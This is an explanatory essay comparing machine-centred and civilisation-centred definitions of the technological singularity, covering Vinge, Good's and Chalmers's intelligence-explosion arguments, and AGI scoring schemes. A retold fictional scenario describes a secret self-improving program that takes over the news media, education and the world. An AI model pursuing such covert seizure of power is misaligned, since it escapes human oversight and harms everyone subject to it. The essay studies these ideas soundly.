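# Definitions of the technological singularity: self-directed enhancement and machine intelligence

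## The word "singularity" and what a definition of it must settle

The technological singularity is a supposed turning point in history at which technology changes human affairs beyond recognition. Writers who use the term agree on little else. Many give machine-centred definitions, which place the turning point at the moment when machine intelligence reaches the human level or starts to grow in a runaway way. Others give civilisation-centred definitions, in which a civilisation passes the singularity once it can keep raising its own capabilities by its own choice, through whatever means it finds. A capability here is what a system can bring about if it chooses to, including improvements to itself. Self-directed enhancement is growth in a system's capabilities that the system itself chooses and carries out.

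The two kinds of definition can lead to opposite conclusions about the same facts. Suppose a society used genetics to make each generation cleverer than the last, kept full control of the process, and never built a thinking machine. It would have passed the singularity under a civilisation-centred definition but not under a machine-centred one.

### From von Neumann to Vinge

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function is no longer well-behaved. The function $1/x$ has one at zero, because its magnitude grows without limit as $x$ approaches zero. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where density becomes infinite and the usual quantities lose their meaning.

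The use of "singularity" in discussions of technology begins with *John von Neumann*, a memoir of the mathematician by his friend and fellow mathematician Stanisław Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs as we know them could not go on. The recollection takes up one sentence, between von Neumann's worry that future people might stop valuing mathematics and a remark about his sense of humour. Later writers often print the sentence as von Neumann's own words, but it is Ulam's summary, and it leaves unclear which of the two men used the word "singularity".

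The sentence mentions technology and human life but not thinking machines. The same memoir describes von Neumann's unfinished theory of automata, but Ulam did not connect that theory to the sentence.

Superhuman minds came in with Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. His website, under *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, lists a January 1983 opinion piece in the magazine *Omni* as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". The text that people usually cite came ten years later. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argued that technology would soon create entities with greater than human intelligence, and he gave the name "the Singularity" to that event. He listed four ways it could come about:

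1. Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. Large computer networks, perhaps together with their users, "wake up" as one superhumanly intelligent entity.
3. The interfaces between people and computers become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
4. Biological science improves the natural human intellect.

Interfaces and biology enhance humans, and the network route may also include the network's users, so the most cited definition in the field is not strictly about machines. Vinge called the approach through networks and interfaces intelligence amplification, a term that now covers any way of raising the intelligence of existing humans, whether by biology, implants or tools. He thought his approach was probably a much easier route to superhuman intelligence than pure artificial intelligence (AI), because the hardest development problems are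 already solved in humans. He even guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could get top marks on any written intelligence test in existence. This raises a small difficulty for his definition. If a person and a computer can together count as one superhuman entity, and such a pair could already get top marks on every written test in 1993, he needs some further standard to explain why the Singularity had not already happened.

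Vinge defined the singularity by its result, superhuman intelligence. "For me, the superhumanity is the essence of the Singularity," he wrote, and he suspected that von Neumann had been thinking only of "normal progress". He expected that progress without superhuman minds would bring a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb. Ulam's sentence and Vinge's definition therefore describe different events, since very fast progress by ordinary humans could satisfy Ulam's but not Vinge's.

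In the *Omni* piece, which the futurist David Wood quotes at length in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*, Vinge writes that it would make little difference whether the work is "cast in silicon or DNA". He kept this view in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), where he speaks of technology that lets us "create (or become)" creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension. Readers have tended to overlook this openness about means. Danaylov (2012), for example, writes in *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* that the *Omni* piece tied the term specifically to intelligent machines.

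An intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every domain is usually called a superintelligence. The term doesn't specify how the intellect is made. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 1997 definition, which Danaylov reprints, allows a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a narrower term because it covers only machines, and a weaker one because the machine only has to do roughly the full range of intellectual work that humans can do.

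### A quantity, its growth and a break in history

A definition of the singularity names an event, but most people who write about the singularity also make a claim about how that event will come about. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) breaks any such hypothesis into three components. It specifies a quantity, holds that the quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and holds that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

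Thorstad picks the general intelligence of artificial agents as the quantity that grows. It would grow through recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves itself or its successor and each version is better at making the next. If this process quickly raises intelligence far beyond the human level, it is an intelligence explosion, a phrase the statistician I. J. Good coined in the 1960s.

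The scheme doesn't require that choice, though. In *Singularity Hypotheses*, a 2012 volume of essays from which Thorstad takes the scheme, Eden, Moor and colleagues collect a range of candidates, including computations per second per dollar and the total output of goods and services. Their oldest example is the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 proposed measuring technological progress by the coal that society burned and later calculated that the curve would reach its critical point in about 2025. A civilisation-centred definition also needs a quantity. It uses capability, although it is far from obvious that anyone could put a single number on that.

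"Accelerating" is ambiguous because growth can be absolute, meaning the amount a quantity gains per year, or relative, meaning that gain as a fraction of the quantity. Under exponential growth, such as a doubling every two years, the absolute gain keeps rising while the relative rate stays constant, so exponential growth accelerates only in the absolute sense. Exponential growth can also be rather slow. Thorstad points out that an intelligence growing at 2 percent a year would need almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, while one doubling every two years would need twenty.

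For this reason most models of an intelligence explosion use hyperbolic growth, in which the relative rate rises too. A simple case is $Q = C/(T - t)$, where $t$ is the time and $C$ and $T$ are constants. As $t$ approaches $T$ the curve climbs towards a vertical line, and $Q$ goes to infinity at a finite date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reserves the phrase "singular growth" for curves of this sort. They are singularities in the mathematician's sense. A break in history requires nothing so extreme, since a large finite rise could also change human life beyond recognition. (Thorstad himself doubts that very fast growth would last long enough to matter.)

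The discontinuity is the hardest component to pin down. Thorstad places it at the point when artificial agents orders of magnitude more intelligent than humans firmly control human destiny. Eden and colleagues find that the comparison with black holes, which many writers use, mixes the idea that the world itself changes radically with the idea that people before the change cannot see past it, as nobody outside a black hole can see past its event horizon. Either can happen without the other, since an enormous change might be quite foreseeable and a modest one a complete surprise.

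How large a break seems also depends on the timescale used to judge it. The physicist Eric Chaisson, one of the contributors to the volume, accepts that change is accelerating and that superintelligence may emerge. But he denies that this would be a discontinuity, because on a cosmic scale he sees no reason to rank it above the earlier appearances of complex systems. He and Thorstad's opponents could agree about every machine ever built and still disagree about whether there was a singularity.

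### Four questions for any definition

Thorstad's components show what a hypothesis claims about growth. They leave out several things that decide which events a definition counts, and four questions bring these out:

- Whose capability grows? The being or group in question is the bearer.
- Who directs the growth? The director is whoever makes the choices that steer it. Bearer and director coincide when people enhance themselves. They differ when engineers improve a machine, and if a network wakes up by accident there may be no director at all.
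- Is the event an achievement or a capacity? An achievement occurs when someone reaches a certain level, for instance when a superintelligence exists. A capacity is there as soon as someone could keep climbing, even if they decide to stay where they are.
- Whom does the event affect? Besides bearers and directors there may be bystanders, whose lives the event changes although they neither grow nor steer.

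The question of whether the singularity is a capacity or an achievement is the easiest to overlook, and Vinge's essay shows why. He predicts that we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era will end shortly afterwards. The means are a capacity, but he defines the Singularity as the creation itself, which is an achievement. He can treat the two as close together in time because he also believes that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will", because every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that a ban would only let someone else get there first. That is an argument about how people behave, and it may be wrong. If a civilisation could hold back, it might have the means for centuries before using them, and a definition has to say whether the singularity happens when the means are acquired or when they are used.

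Writers who have published definitions answer these questions in different ways, often without noticing. In the 2012 volume, for example, the computer scientist Amnon Eden and his co-authors treated acceleration and discontinuity as jointly necessary and sufficient for a manuscript to count as about the singularity. Eden's formula in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016) adds superintelligence as a third term. A footnote explains that the earlier version left it out because he and his co-authors took it to be implied.

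The omission matters because Adams's coal curve qualifies under the two-term version but not under the three-term version. Ulam's sentence, to which Eden traces the modern term, also fails the three-term version. Eden concludes that the word covers two very different scenarios, one in which machines become superintelligent and one in which humans do, by merging their biology with technology. His formula fits both, so it leaves open whether machines or humans become superintelligent.

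Wood's definition in Transpolitica settles that question. It has four elements: a forthcoming and unprecedented discontinuity in human history; a trigger, which is the emergence of AIs comprehensively more intelligent than humans; a short duration, at most perhaps a decade; and outcomes that are practically impossible to foresee. He says that this fits Vinge's writings, but the second element rules out the two routes by which humans become superintelligent. The threshold also varies within the chapter, which opens by describing the Singularity as the anticipated creation of AGI, a lower bar than an AI that surpasses us across the board.

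In a passage that Danaylov reprints, the futurist John Smart expects technological change in our local environment to become "fully autonomous in its self-development", to surpass humans in mental complexity, or to improve itself in what looks to us like an instant. Any one of these would be enough, at least at first. The autonomy condition is unusual because it concerns who directs the change rather than how intelligent anything is.

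| Definition | Whose capability grows | Who directs | Achievement or capacity | Whom it affects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge, 1993 | Machines, networks with their users, or enhanced humans | Left open | Achievement | Humans, whose era ends |
| Eden, 2016 | Machines or enhanced humans | Left open | Achievement | Humanity, for ill or good depending on the scenario |
| Wood, in Transpolitica | AIs only | Left open | Achievement | Humanity |
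| Smart, in Danaylov | Technology in our surroundings | The technology itself, on one of three conditions | Either, depending on the condition | Left open |

The column on direction is mostly blank. Vinge expects the decisive event to be a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers involved, and Wood allows that AGI might emerge by accident from a new combination of existing parts. Neither thinks such an accident would make the event any less of a singularity, but it would for anyone who defines the singularity as self-directed enhancement.

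### Definitions and forecasts

A definition settles what would count as the singularity, not whether or when it will happen. Evidence about computers or brains can therefore undermine a forecast without making the definition any worse. Thorstad's paper depends on this distinction, since he states the singularity hypothesis as exactly as he can in order to argue that it is probably false. Vinge also kept definition and forecast apart in his 2007 talk, where he defined the Singularity in a couple of sentences and then considered futures in which it never happens.

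Other writers include a forecast in the definition. Eden and colleagues introduce the singularity as an event or phase that will radically change human civilisation before the middle of the 21st century. On a strict reading, the same change in 2060 would not be a singularity. Wood's word "forthcoming" also implies a prediction, though a less specific one. His requirement that outcomes be impossible to foresee is stranger, because it makes whether an event counts as a singularity depend on how good the forecasters are. If somebody in the 2020s had described the aftermath correctly and for good reasons, the event would fail the definition even if it produced many superintelligent machines.

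A definition of the singularity that includes dates or predictions can be repaired by removing them. In 1993 Vinge said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. *The Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2010) repeats that range alongside a definition that mentions no year. If 2030 passes without superhuman intelligence, Vinge will have been wrong about the timing, but his definition will be just as useful.

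## Definitions centred on machine intelligence

Among writers who tie the singularity to machines, some mean the arrival of AGI, some the arrival of superintelligence, and some an intelligence explosion. AGI and superintelligence are levels of ability, which a machine could reach by any route and at any speed, whereas an intelligence explosion is a process that has to be both recursive and fast. The three are easily confused because people who expect one of them usually expect the others soon afterwards.

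### Levels of ability and the process of explosion

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) defines three levels of machine intelligence in *The Singularity*. "AI" means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, and "AI+" means one more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers's AI is roughly AGI, and he equates AI++ with superintelligence. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter (2012) calls AI+ a super-intelligence in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, so a machine slightly more intelligent than the most intelligent human would be superintelligent by Hutter's definition but not by Chalmers's.

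Chalmers uses "singularity" for an intelligence explosion, whether or not any quantity becomes infinite. Hutter reserves the term for an infinite change in some observable quantity within a finite time, and treats an intelligence explosion as a lesser event. He thinks the laws of physics probably rule out such an infinite change.

If engineers scanned a human brain and simulated it neuron by neuron, they would have AGI, but a more accurate simulation would only be a more faithful copy of the same person. Unless someone found another way to make machines more intelligent, they would stay at the human level and there would be no intelligence explosion.

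Superintelligence could also arrive without an intelligence explosion. Human engineers might improve their machines slightly each year for centuries, doing all the work themselves, until a machine was far more intelligent than any human. Or they might build such a machine in a single step, and it might not try to build a successor. Even recursive self-improvement would not be enough for an explosion if each version needed fifty years to design the next.

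Chalmers points out that an intelligence explosion could in principle start before AGI, from a system well below the human level, provided the system could improve itself. AGI would then be an intermediate stage in the process.

### Good's argument

I. J. Good had the main idea by 1959. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine could "be put to work designing an even better machine", and that an "explosion" would follow. People would hand over all the problems of science and technology and would no longer need to work. The version that everyone cites is *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument takes only a few lines. With the steps that Chalmers fills in, it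 runs:

1. Humans build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So the machine is a better designer than any human, and can design something better than the best machine humans can design. Since humans designed it, it can design something better than itself.
4. The same goes for the machine it designs, and for the next one.
5. Each machine does what it is capable of doing.
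6. So there is a series of ever more intelligent machines, which leaves human intelligence far behind.

Good's claim that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow seems too strong. Step 3 holds because an ultraintelligent machine, by definition, beats humans at every intellectual activity. But step 4 needs the second machine to be a better designer than the first, and the definition compares the first machine only with humans. The second machine might be better at physics and chess but no better at designing machines. Even if step 4 is true, the improvements can continue forever and still add up to little, just as the series 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on keeps rising but never passes 1. Good needed a further assumption about the size of the improvements.

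Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention humans need make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. People often leave out this condition when they quote him.

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers restates the argument so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to choose a premise to reject:

1. AI will exist within centuries.
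2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades.
4. So AI++ will exist within centuries too, though perhaps a little later.

Chalmers is far more cautious about dates than Good, who predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Chalmers also qualifies every step with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. It could be a war, an energy shortage or a decision not to go ahead.

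The most serious objection from the philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) is that humanity may die out first. Chalmers can accept this, because extinction is a defeater. But his conclusion is then more about what machines could do than about what will happen. If the argument works, machines will be capable of an intelligence explosion unless something stops them from using their abilities, and Chalmers thinks that a lack of motivation, or active prevention, is most likely to stop them. He asked cadets and staff at the West Point military academy whether the United States might block such research. They thought it would not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to get there first.

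Chalmers supports the first premise mainly by arguing that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be AI. The physicist Roger Penrose objects that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build machines that use those processes, since his argument doesn't require an ordinary computer. The philosopher John Searle objects that a perfect simulation of a brain might still have no mind. In response, Chalmers measures intelligence purely by behaviour, because a system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood anything. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) make a similar point with chess programs, which pursue goals intelligently without being conscious.

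A second, weaker argument for the premise is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so humans, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. But Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligence might evolve on only one planet in a billion, and everyone who wondered about it would still live on such a planet. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers concedes enough of this objection to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

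Chalmers's second premise, the step from AI to AI+, depends on what he calls an extendible method. A method of making intelligent systems is extendible if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent ones. Ordinary reproduction isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't obviously extendible either. Chalmers expects machine learning to be extendible, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer.

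Chalmers finds it implausible that human intelligence is already at a peak from which no easy path leads upwards, but he doesn't claim to refute this objection. The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method extends without limit. That is probably true, but this premise requires only that a method extend far enough to get from AI to AI+.

In his third premise, Chalmers repairs the gap in Good's argument by assuming that each machine in the series is more intelligent than the last by at least a fixed amount, $\delta$. To justify this assumption, he needs the *proportionality thesis*, which states that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

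How far intelligence grows depends greatly on whether the thesis holds. If each machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, intelligence grows a hundredfold in 49 generations. If the first gain is 10 percent but each later gain is half the one before, intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above where it started, however many generations there are. Both series are recursive self-improvement, and Good's reasoning fits both equally well.

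McDermott pressed this point, and Chalmers replied that the argument stipulates a minimum size for each step, so a series of shrinking steps is no counterexample to its logic. That is correct, but it doesn't show that such a minimum exists. His evidence for one is rather thin. He says that even among humans, a modest difference in design ability can produce a huge difference in results, as when Alan Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. One could as easily credit the result to the mathematics that Turing inherited. Chalmers also argues that it would be surprising if evolution had happened to stop close to the highest possible intelligence. This is more convincing, but even if the limit is far above human intelligence, diminishing returns could stop progress long before that limit.

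He also argues that even if intelligence levels off, machines might still get much faster and more numerous. A being that could do in one second what the Manhattan Project did in five years would, in his view, be close to superintelligent for most purposes.

Chalmers was disappointed that none of his commentators focused on the proportionality thesis, because he suspects the whole argument largely depends on it. The best test of the thesis may be a parody suggested by a teacher in one of his audiences. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is one kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. Nobody expects this, presumably because a teacher who is 10 percent better doesn't produce pupils who are 10 percent better at teaching. The parody has the same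 form as Good's argument, so if machine design is different, facts about machine design must explain why.

The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers admits that if it succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, such as a logarithmic one. He restricts it to measures that fit our intuitions about who is more intelligent than whom, and by how much. But it is unclear whether anyone has firm intuitions of this sort about machines far more intelligent than humans.

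Perhaps for this reason, Chalmers also gives a version that doesn't mention intelligence. Take any measurable ability $G$, such as programming skill. Suppose that humans can create a system with $\delta$ times as much of it as they have, and that systems with more of it can create systems with proportionately more still. After $n$ generations, the ability is at least $\delta^n$ times the human level. This version leaves open how long a generation takes, which Chalmers handles separately by supposing that AI+ runs on much faster hardware than brains do.

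Whether the growth of $G$ matters depends on whether other abilities grow with it. Chalmers finds this more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* illustrates Good's idea with AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go by playing millions of games against itself. Within days it could beat the earlier versions that had defeated the best human players. As its play improved, it had better games to learn from, which created a feedback loop. But skill at Go does not help in designing learning systems, and the loop improved only the program's play.

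### Which schools need machines

In a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted writers on the singularity into three schools and attributed to each a core claim and a strong claim.

The core claim of the accelerating change school, whose best-known member is the futurist Ray Kurzweil, is that technological change feeds on itself and so speeds up. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, which allow fairly precise predictions of when new technologies will arrive. Neither claim requires machine intelligence. *Singularity*, an entry on Yudkowsky's online forum LessWrong, includes gene sequencing and the resolution of brain scans among the school's evidence. The school's forecasts include artificial intelligence, but only as one milestone on the curve.

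The event horizon school, which Yudkowsky associates with Vinge, holds that technology will soon improve on human intelligence and that this will make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable, because predicting what a superhuman mind will do requires being at least as smart as it is. The school's definition requires superhuman minds, but they don't have to be machines, as Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence show.

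The core claim of the intelligence explosion school is that minds which can improve intelligence will use the gain to improve it further. These minds need not be machines, although the school goes back to Good, who wrote about machines. Yudkowsky's example is people with brain-computer interfaces who design the next generation of interfaces. LessWrong adds genetically altered humans as a possibility.

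The strong claim of the intelligence explosion school is that each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, and that progress moves from the timescale of neurons to that of transistors. A process that depends on biological brains can't run at the speed of transistors, so machines are essential to this school only when it adds the claim about speed.

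According to Yudkowsky, the three core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, someone who extends today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, has to deny both that the period is unpredictable and that progress will be much faster once such AI exists.

### How sharp is the AGI threshold?

Some definitions place the singularity at the arrival of AGI, so applying them requires a way to tell when AGI has arrived. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to provide one. Its more than thirty authors include the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the field. The paper defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of "a well-educated adult".

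"A Definition of AGI" bases its measure of machine intelligence on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists drew up from about a century of test results. The measure covers ten broad abilities from the theory, each worth 10 percent of the total score. Models are tested on tasks adapted from those psychologists use on people, and a score of 100 percent counts as AGI.

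| Ability (maximum 10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

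GPT-5 more than doubled GPT-4's score but scored zero for storing new memories. Brett Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent. With each ability weighted equally, a machine could score 90 percent without being able to store new memories.

The researcher Fares Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, takes the objection further. An ordinary average lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another, so he replaces it with a family of averages,

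$$\text{AGI}_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p},$$

where $s_i$ is the score on ability $i$ and $n$ is the number of abilities. With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, low scores drag the result down more and more, through the geometric mean at $p = 0$ to the harmonic mean at $p = -1$. Fourati averages the results over that whole range. GPT-4 drops from 27 to 7 percent, and GPT-5 from 58 to 24 percent (he starts one point above the figure that Hendrycks and colleagues now give).

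Fourati's figures are also partly arbitrary. A geometric mean is zero if any score is zero, so GPT-5's is 16 percent only because he replaces zeros with a tiny positive constant. He notes that 24 percent is close to GPT-5's score on ARC-AGI-2, a hard test of abstract reasoning, but a match between percentages on unrelated scales is weak evidence. He does show that the same test results can put a model more than halfway to AGI or less than a quarter of the way there, depending on how one combines them.

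Other researchers do not set a single threshold for AGI. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) describes the "Levels of AGI" framework of Morris and colleagues as separating how well a system performs particular tasks from how wide a range of tasks it can handle. This approach is probably more accurate, but anyone who defines the singularity as the arrival of AGI then has to specify which level counts.

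A perfect score on a single benchmark wouldn't settle the matter either. A model that solved every puzzle in a set that humans can solve in full could still lack abilities that the puzzles don't test. If it solved nearly all of them with memory-management software from its developer, but far fewer without it, whether it had matched humans would depend on whether that software counts as part of the machine. Reynolds raises a similar question when he says that current models use outside retrieval to fake a lasting memory.

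Even a precise AGI threshold might be the wrong one for predicting an intelligence explosion, because a well-educated adult usually can't design an AI system. Hendrycks and colleagues measure core mental abilities rather than specialised professional skill, so a machine could score 100 percent and still be useless at AI research. Another machine could do excellent AI research without long-term memory if its notes were good enough. According to Scientific American, what matters for superintelligence is whether a system can reliably redesign and upgrade itself, regardless of its label.

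### The case for tying the singularity to machines

Despite these troubles, one good reason to define the singularity by machines is that the explosion version describes a mechanism. A rising curve of coal consumption or computing power gives no reason to expect a break in history, but Good's loop does if the proportionality thesis is roughly true. Later writers have described the loop in more detail. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes AI that improves its own software, AI that also improves chip technology, and AI that improves chip production as well. The software loop has the shortest delays, because developers only have to train a new model, and the production loop has the longest, because it requires building factories.

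A proposed mechanism can also be checked. People can examine whether better models speed up development of the next ones, and by how much, and AI laboratories have begun to publish figures on how much of their own research they have automated. The findings could go against either side. If large gains in research ability kept producing ever smaller gains in the next model, that would be strong evidence against an intelligence explosion.

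Hutter questions how far such checking could go. If everything in a society of machines sped up uniformly, its members would notice nothing, and humans outside would soon find its activity as unintelligible as random noise. He asks whether an explosion that nobody experiences has happened. Chalmers replies that the speed-up would probably be uneven, so the machines would have slower processes to compare themselves with. In any case, the problem arises only late in the process, and human observers would have plenty to measure before then.

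Many people prefer machine-centred definitions because they are concerned about danger. Good wrote in 1959 that the result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. Chalmers argues that emulated or enhanced humans would probably keep the basic values of the people they came from, which are flawed in ways we at least understand. A machine that engineers design from scratch would not inherit those values. Someone who mainly wants a word for the most dangerous event in prospect therefore has reason to exclude genetically enhanced humans from the definition.

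But Chalmers's own categories don't divide cases this way. He stipulates that people with computer implants count as artificial, so a sufficiently enhanced person would be an AI+ with human values. An explosion also counts as a singularity on his definition even if its designers choose the machines' values well and everything goes as they hoped. The danger seems to depend more on who chooses the new minds' goals, and how well, than on what the minds are made of.

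## Definitions centred on self-directed enhancement

Civilisation-centred definitions start from who directs the enhancement and leave open what that agent is made of. In the fullest version, the singularity is the point at which a civilisation acquires the capacity for sustained, self-directed growth in its own capabilities.

This wording seems to have no standard source. None of the definitions Danaylov collected uses it. The closest is John Smart's, which requires technology to become autonomous in its own development but doesn't mention a civilisation. The full version combines ideas from several people. The biologist Julian Huxley wrote in 1957 that the human species could transcend itself if it wished. The physicist Max Tegmark ranks forms of life by how far they can design themselves, and the AI researcher Andrew Critch has defined a kind of singularity by what a company could do if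 it chose. The idea of growth that makes further growth possible is at least as old as Good's argument.

### The clauses one by one

A civilisation here is a society whose members pool their knowledge and pass it on. They could be humans, another species, machines or a mixture. An individual or a single machine that improves while the society around it stays the same does not count. Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017) opens with a story that shows the difference. As the economist Robin Hanson retells it in his review, *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, a small team secretly starts a program that redesigns its own software four times in five hours. Over the following months, the program takes over the news media, education and finally the world. If the definition covered any system, the singularity in this story would happen on the first day, when nobody outside the team has noticed anything. Because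 it covers only civilisations, the singularity happens later, once the program's growth has become the growth of the society around it, though it is hard to say exactly when that is.

Capability is wider than intelligence, because it takes in tools, knowledge and institutions as well as minds. One way to make it exact is to write $A_t$ for the set of things a civilisation could bring about at time $t$. Its capabilities have grown by a later time $u$ if

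$$A_t \subsetneq A_u,$$

which means that it can still do everything it could do before, and something more. This has the advantage that nobody needs to put a number on capability. But it is too strict, since a civilisation that cured every cancer and forgot one method of weaving would not have grown. In practice people have to judge which abilities matter, and some of the trouble with measurement comes back.

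The word "capabilities" excludes growth in anything else, such as population or complexity. Complexity can grow without capability, although Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, describes the two as rising together since evolution began. For example, a society could deliberately add new laws and ceremonies every year and become steadily more complex, even if it could have carried out any of them a thousand years earlier. Without the word "capabilities", the definition would count this society as having passed the singularity, because its growth is sustained and self-directed.

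Growth is self-directed if the civilisation itself chooses it and carries it out. The clause covers schools and research programmes but not natural selection, which improves bacteria without anyone choosing the improvements. It also excludes improvements supplied by outsiders. Suppose visitors from another star install an improvement in everyone's machines every ten years and explain nothing. The inhabitants' capabilities grow for as long as the visits continue, but they pass the singularity only if they learn to produce the improvements themselves.

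Growth is sustained if each round of enhancement leaves the civilisation able to carry out another. A society that discovered one drug to improve everybody's memory by a fifth, but could find no further enhancements, would have chosen its own enhancement without sustaining it. The drug would be enough to meet the definition if the word "sustained" were left out. Sustained growth does not have to be fast or speed up.

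Erden describes how growth could keep going. An agent with a better model of its surroundings can act more effectively. It may then build tools or otherwise change its environment, which lets it learn things it couldn't learn before and improve the model again. Erden has AI systems in mind, but the same cycle describes a society that uses its knowledge to build telescopes and then learns from what it sees through them. The cycle works only if the agent or society keeps what it has learned. One of Erden's main complaints about neural networks is that training them on a new task destroys what they learned from earlier ones.

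### Having a capacity and using it

This definition differs from others mainly in requiring only the "capacity" for self-enhancement. A civilisation that could go on enhancing itself but decides, after careful thought, to stay as it is has still passed the singularity. If the definition required the growth to begin, that civilisation would not have passed the singularity, and might never do so.

But "could" is vague, so the definition needs to specify what counts as something a civilisation could do. Critch's concept of a *fully general tech company* is more explicit than most on this point. It is a technology company that could become a world leader in essentially any industry with about a year of effort, once its board and chief executive had agreed to do so.

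Both details matter for civilisations too. Without a time limit, people in the Stone Age arguably already had the capacity, since a long enough series of good choices could have led them to any technology we have now. This is one source of the objection that civilisation has always qualified. A limit of a year would be far too short for a whole civilisation, but acquiring the capacity can only be an event if there is some limit.

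The question of who decides is harder, because a civilisation has no single decision-making body. Suppose that rival states have all the necessary laboratories between them, but each would sabotage any programme that the others started. They could enhance themselves indefinitely if everyone agreed, but they have no way of reaching agreement. It seems better to say that they have the capacity only if they have a working way to make the decision and act on it. On a more lenient reading, humanity would also have the capacity to end all war immediately, since it could do so if everyone agreed. The stricter requirement has the odd result that a treaty could be the singularity. If the laboratories had existed for decades and only politics stood in the way, the turning point would come when the states settled their quarrel, even without any new technology.

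Gaining the capacity for enhancement is arguably a turning point even if the civilisation in the first example then carries on exactly as before. One could object that its affairs have not changed beyond recognition, but Huxley's essay *Transhumanism*, first published in 1957, suggests a partial answer. It compares humanity to someone suddenly appointed managing director of evolution who "can't refuse the job". Whatever humans do, including nothing, affects the future course of evolution on Earth. Similarly, a civilisation that lacks the capacity for enhancement has to stay as it is. Once it has the capacity, staying as it is becomes a policy, which its members can dispute, defend and reverse. That is a real change, although perhaps not one that an outside observer would notice.

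The objection about evidence is more worrying. An unused capacity is hard to detect, and it is especially hard to know that it would support sustained growth. A civilisation might believe it could keep improving itself for centuries when the third round of improvements would be the last. To find out, it would have to try, or have a very good theory of where improvements come from. People can at least test whether a machine does what humans do.

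### Published relatives of the definition

Critch calls the moment when a technology company becomes fully general a *tech company singularity*. A company still counts as fully general if it holds back, for instance to avoid regulators' attention or risks to public health. He contrasts a tech company singularity with an *AI singularity*, the transition from narrow AI to AGI. Either could come first. He thinks a tech company singularity before AGI would be especially important, because such a company might help prevent dangerous autonomous systems. In July 2021 he predicted a tech company singularity between 2030 and 2035, and in April 2022 he revised the range to between 2027 and 2033.

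Critch's condition, like the civilisation-centred definition, emphasises capacity, but it applies to a single company and concerns breadth rather than growth. A company could have the capacity to lead every industry with current technology without knowing how to improve that technology. A civilisation could also have the capacity for sustained growth spread across ten thousand specialised firms, none of which could do much outside its own trade.

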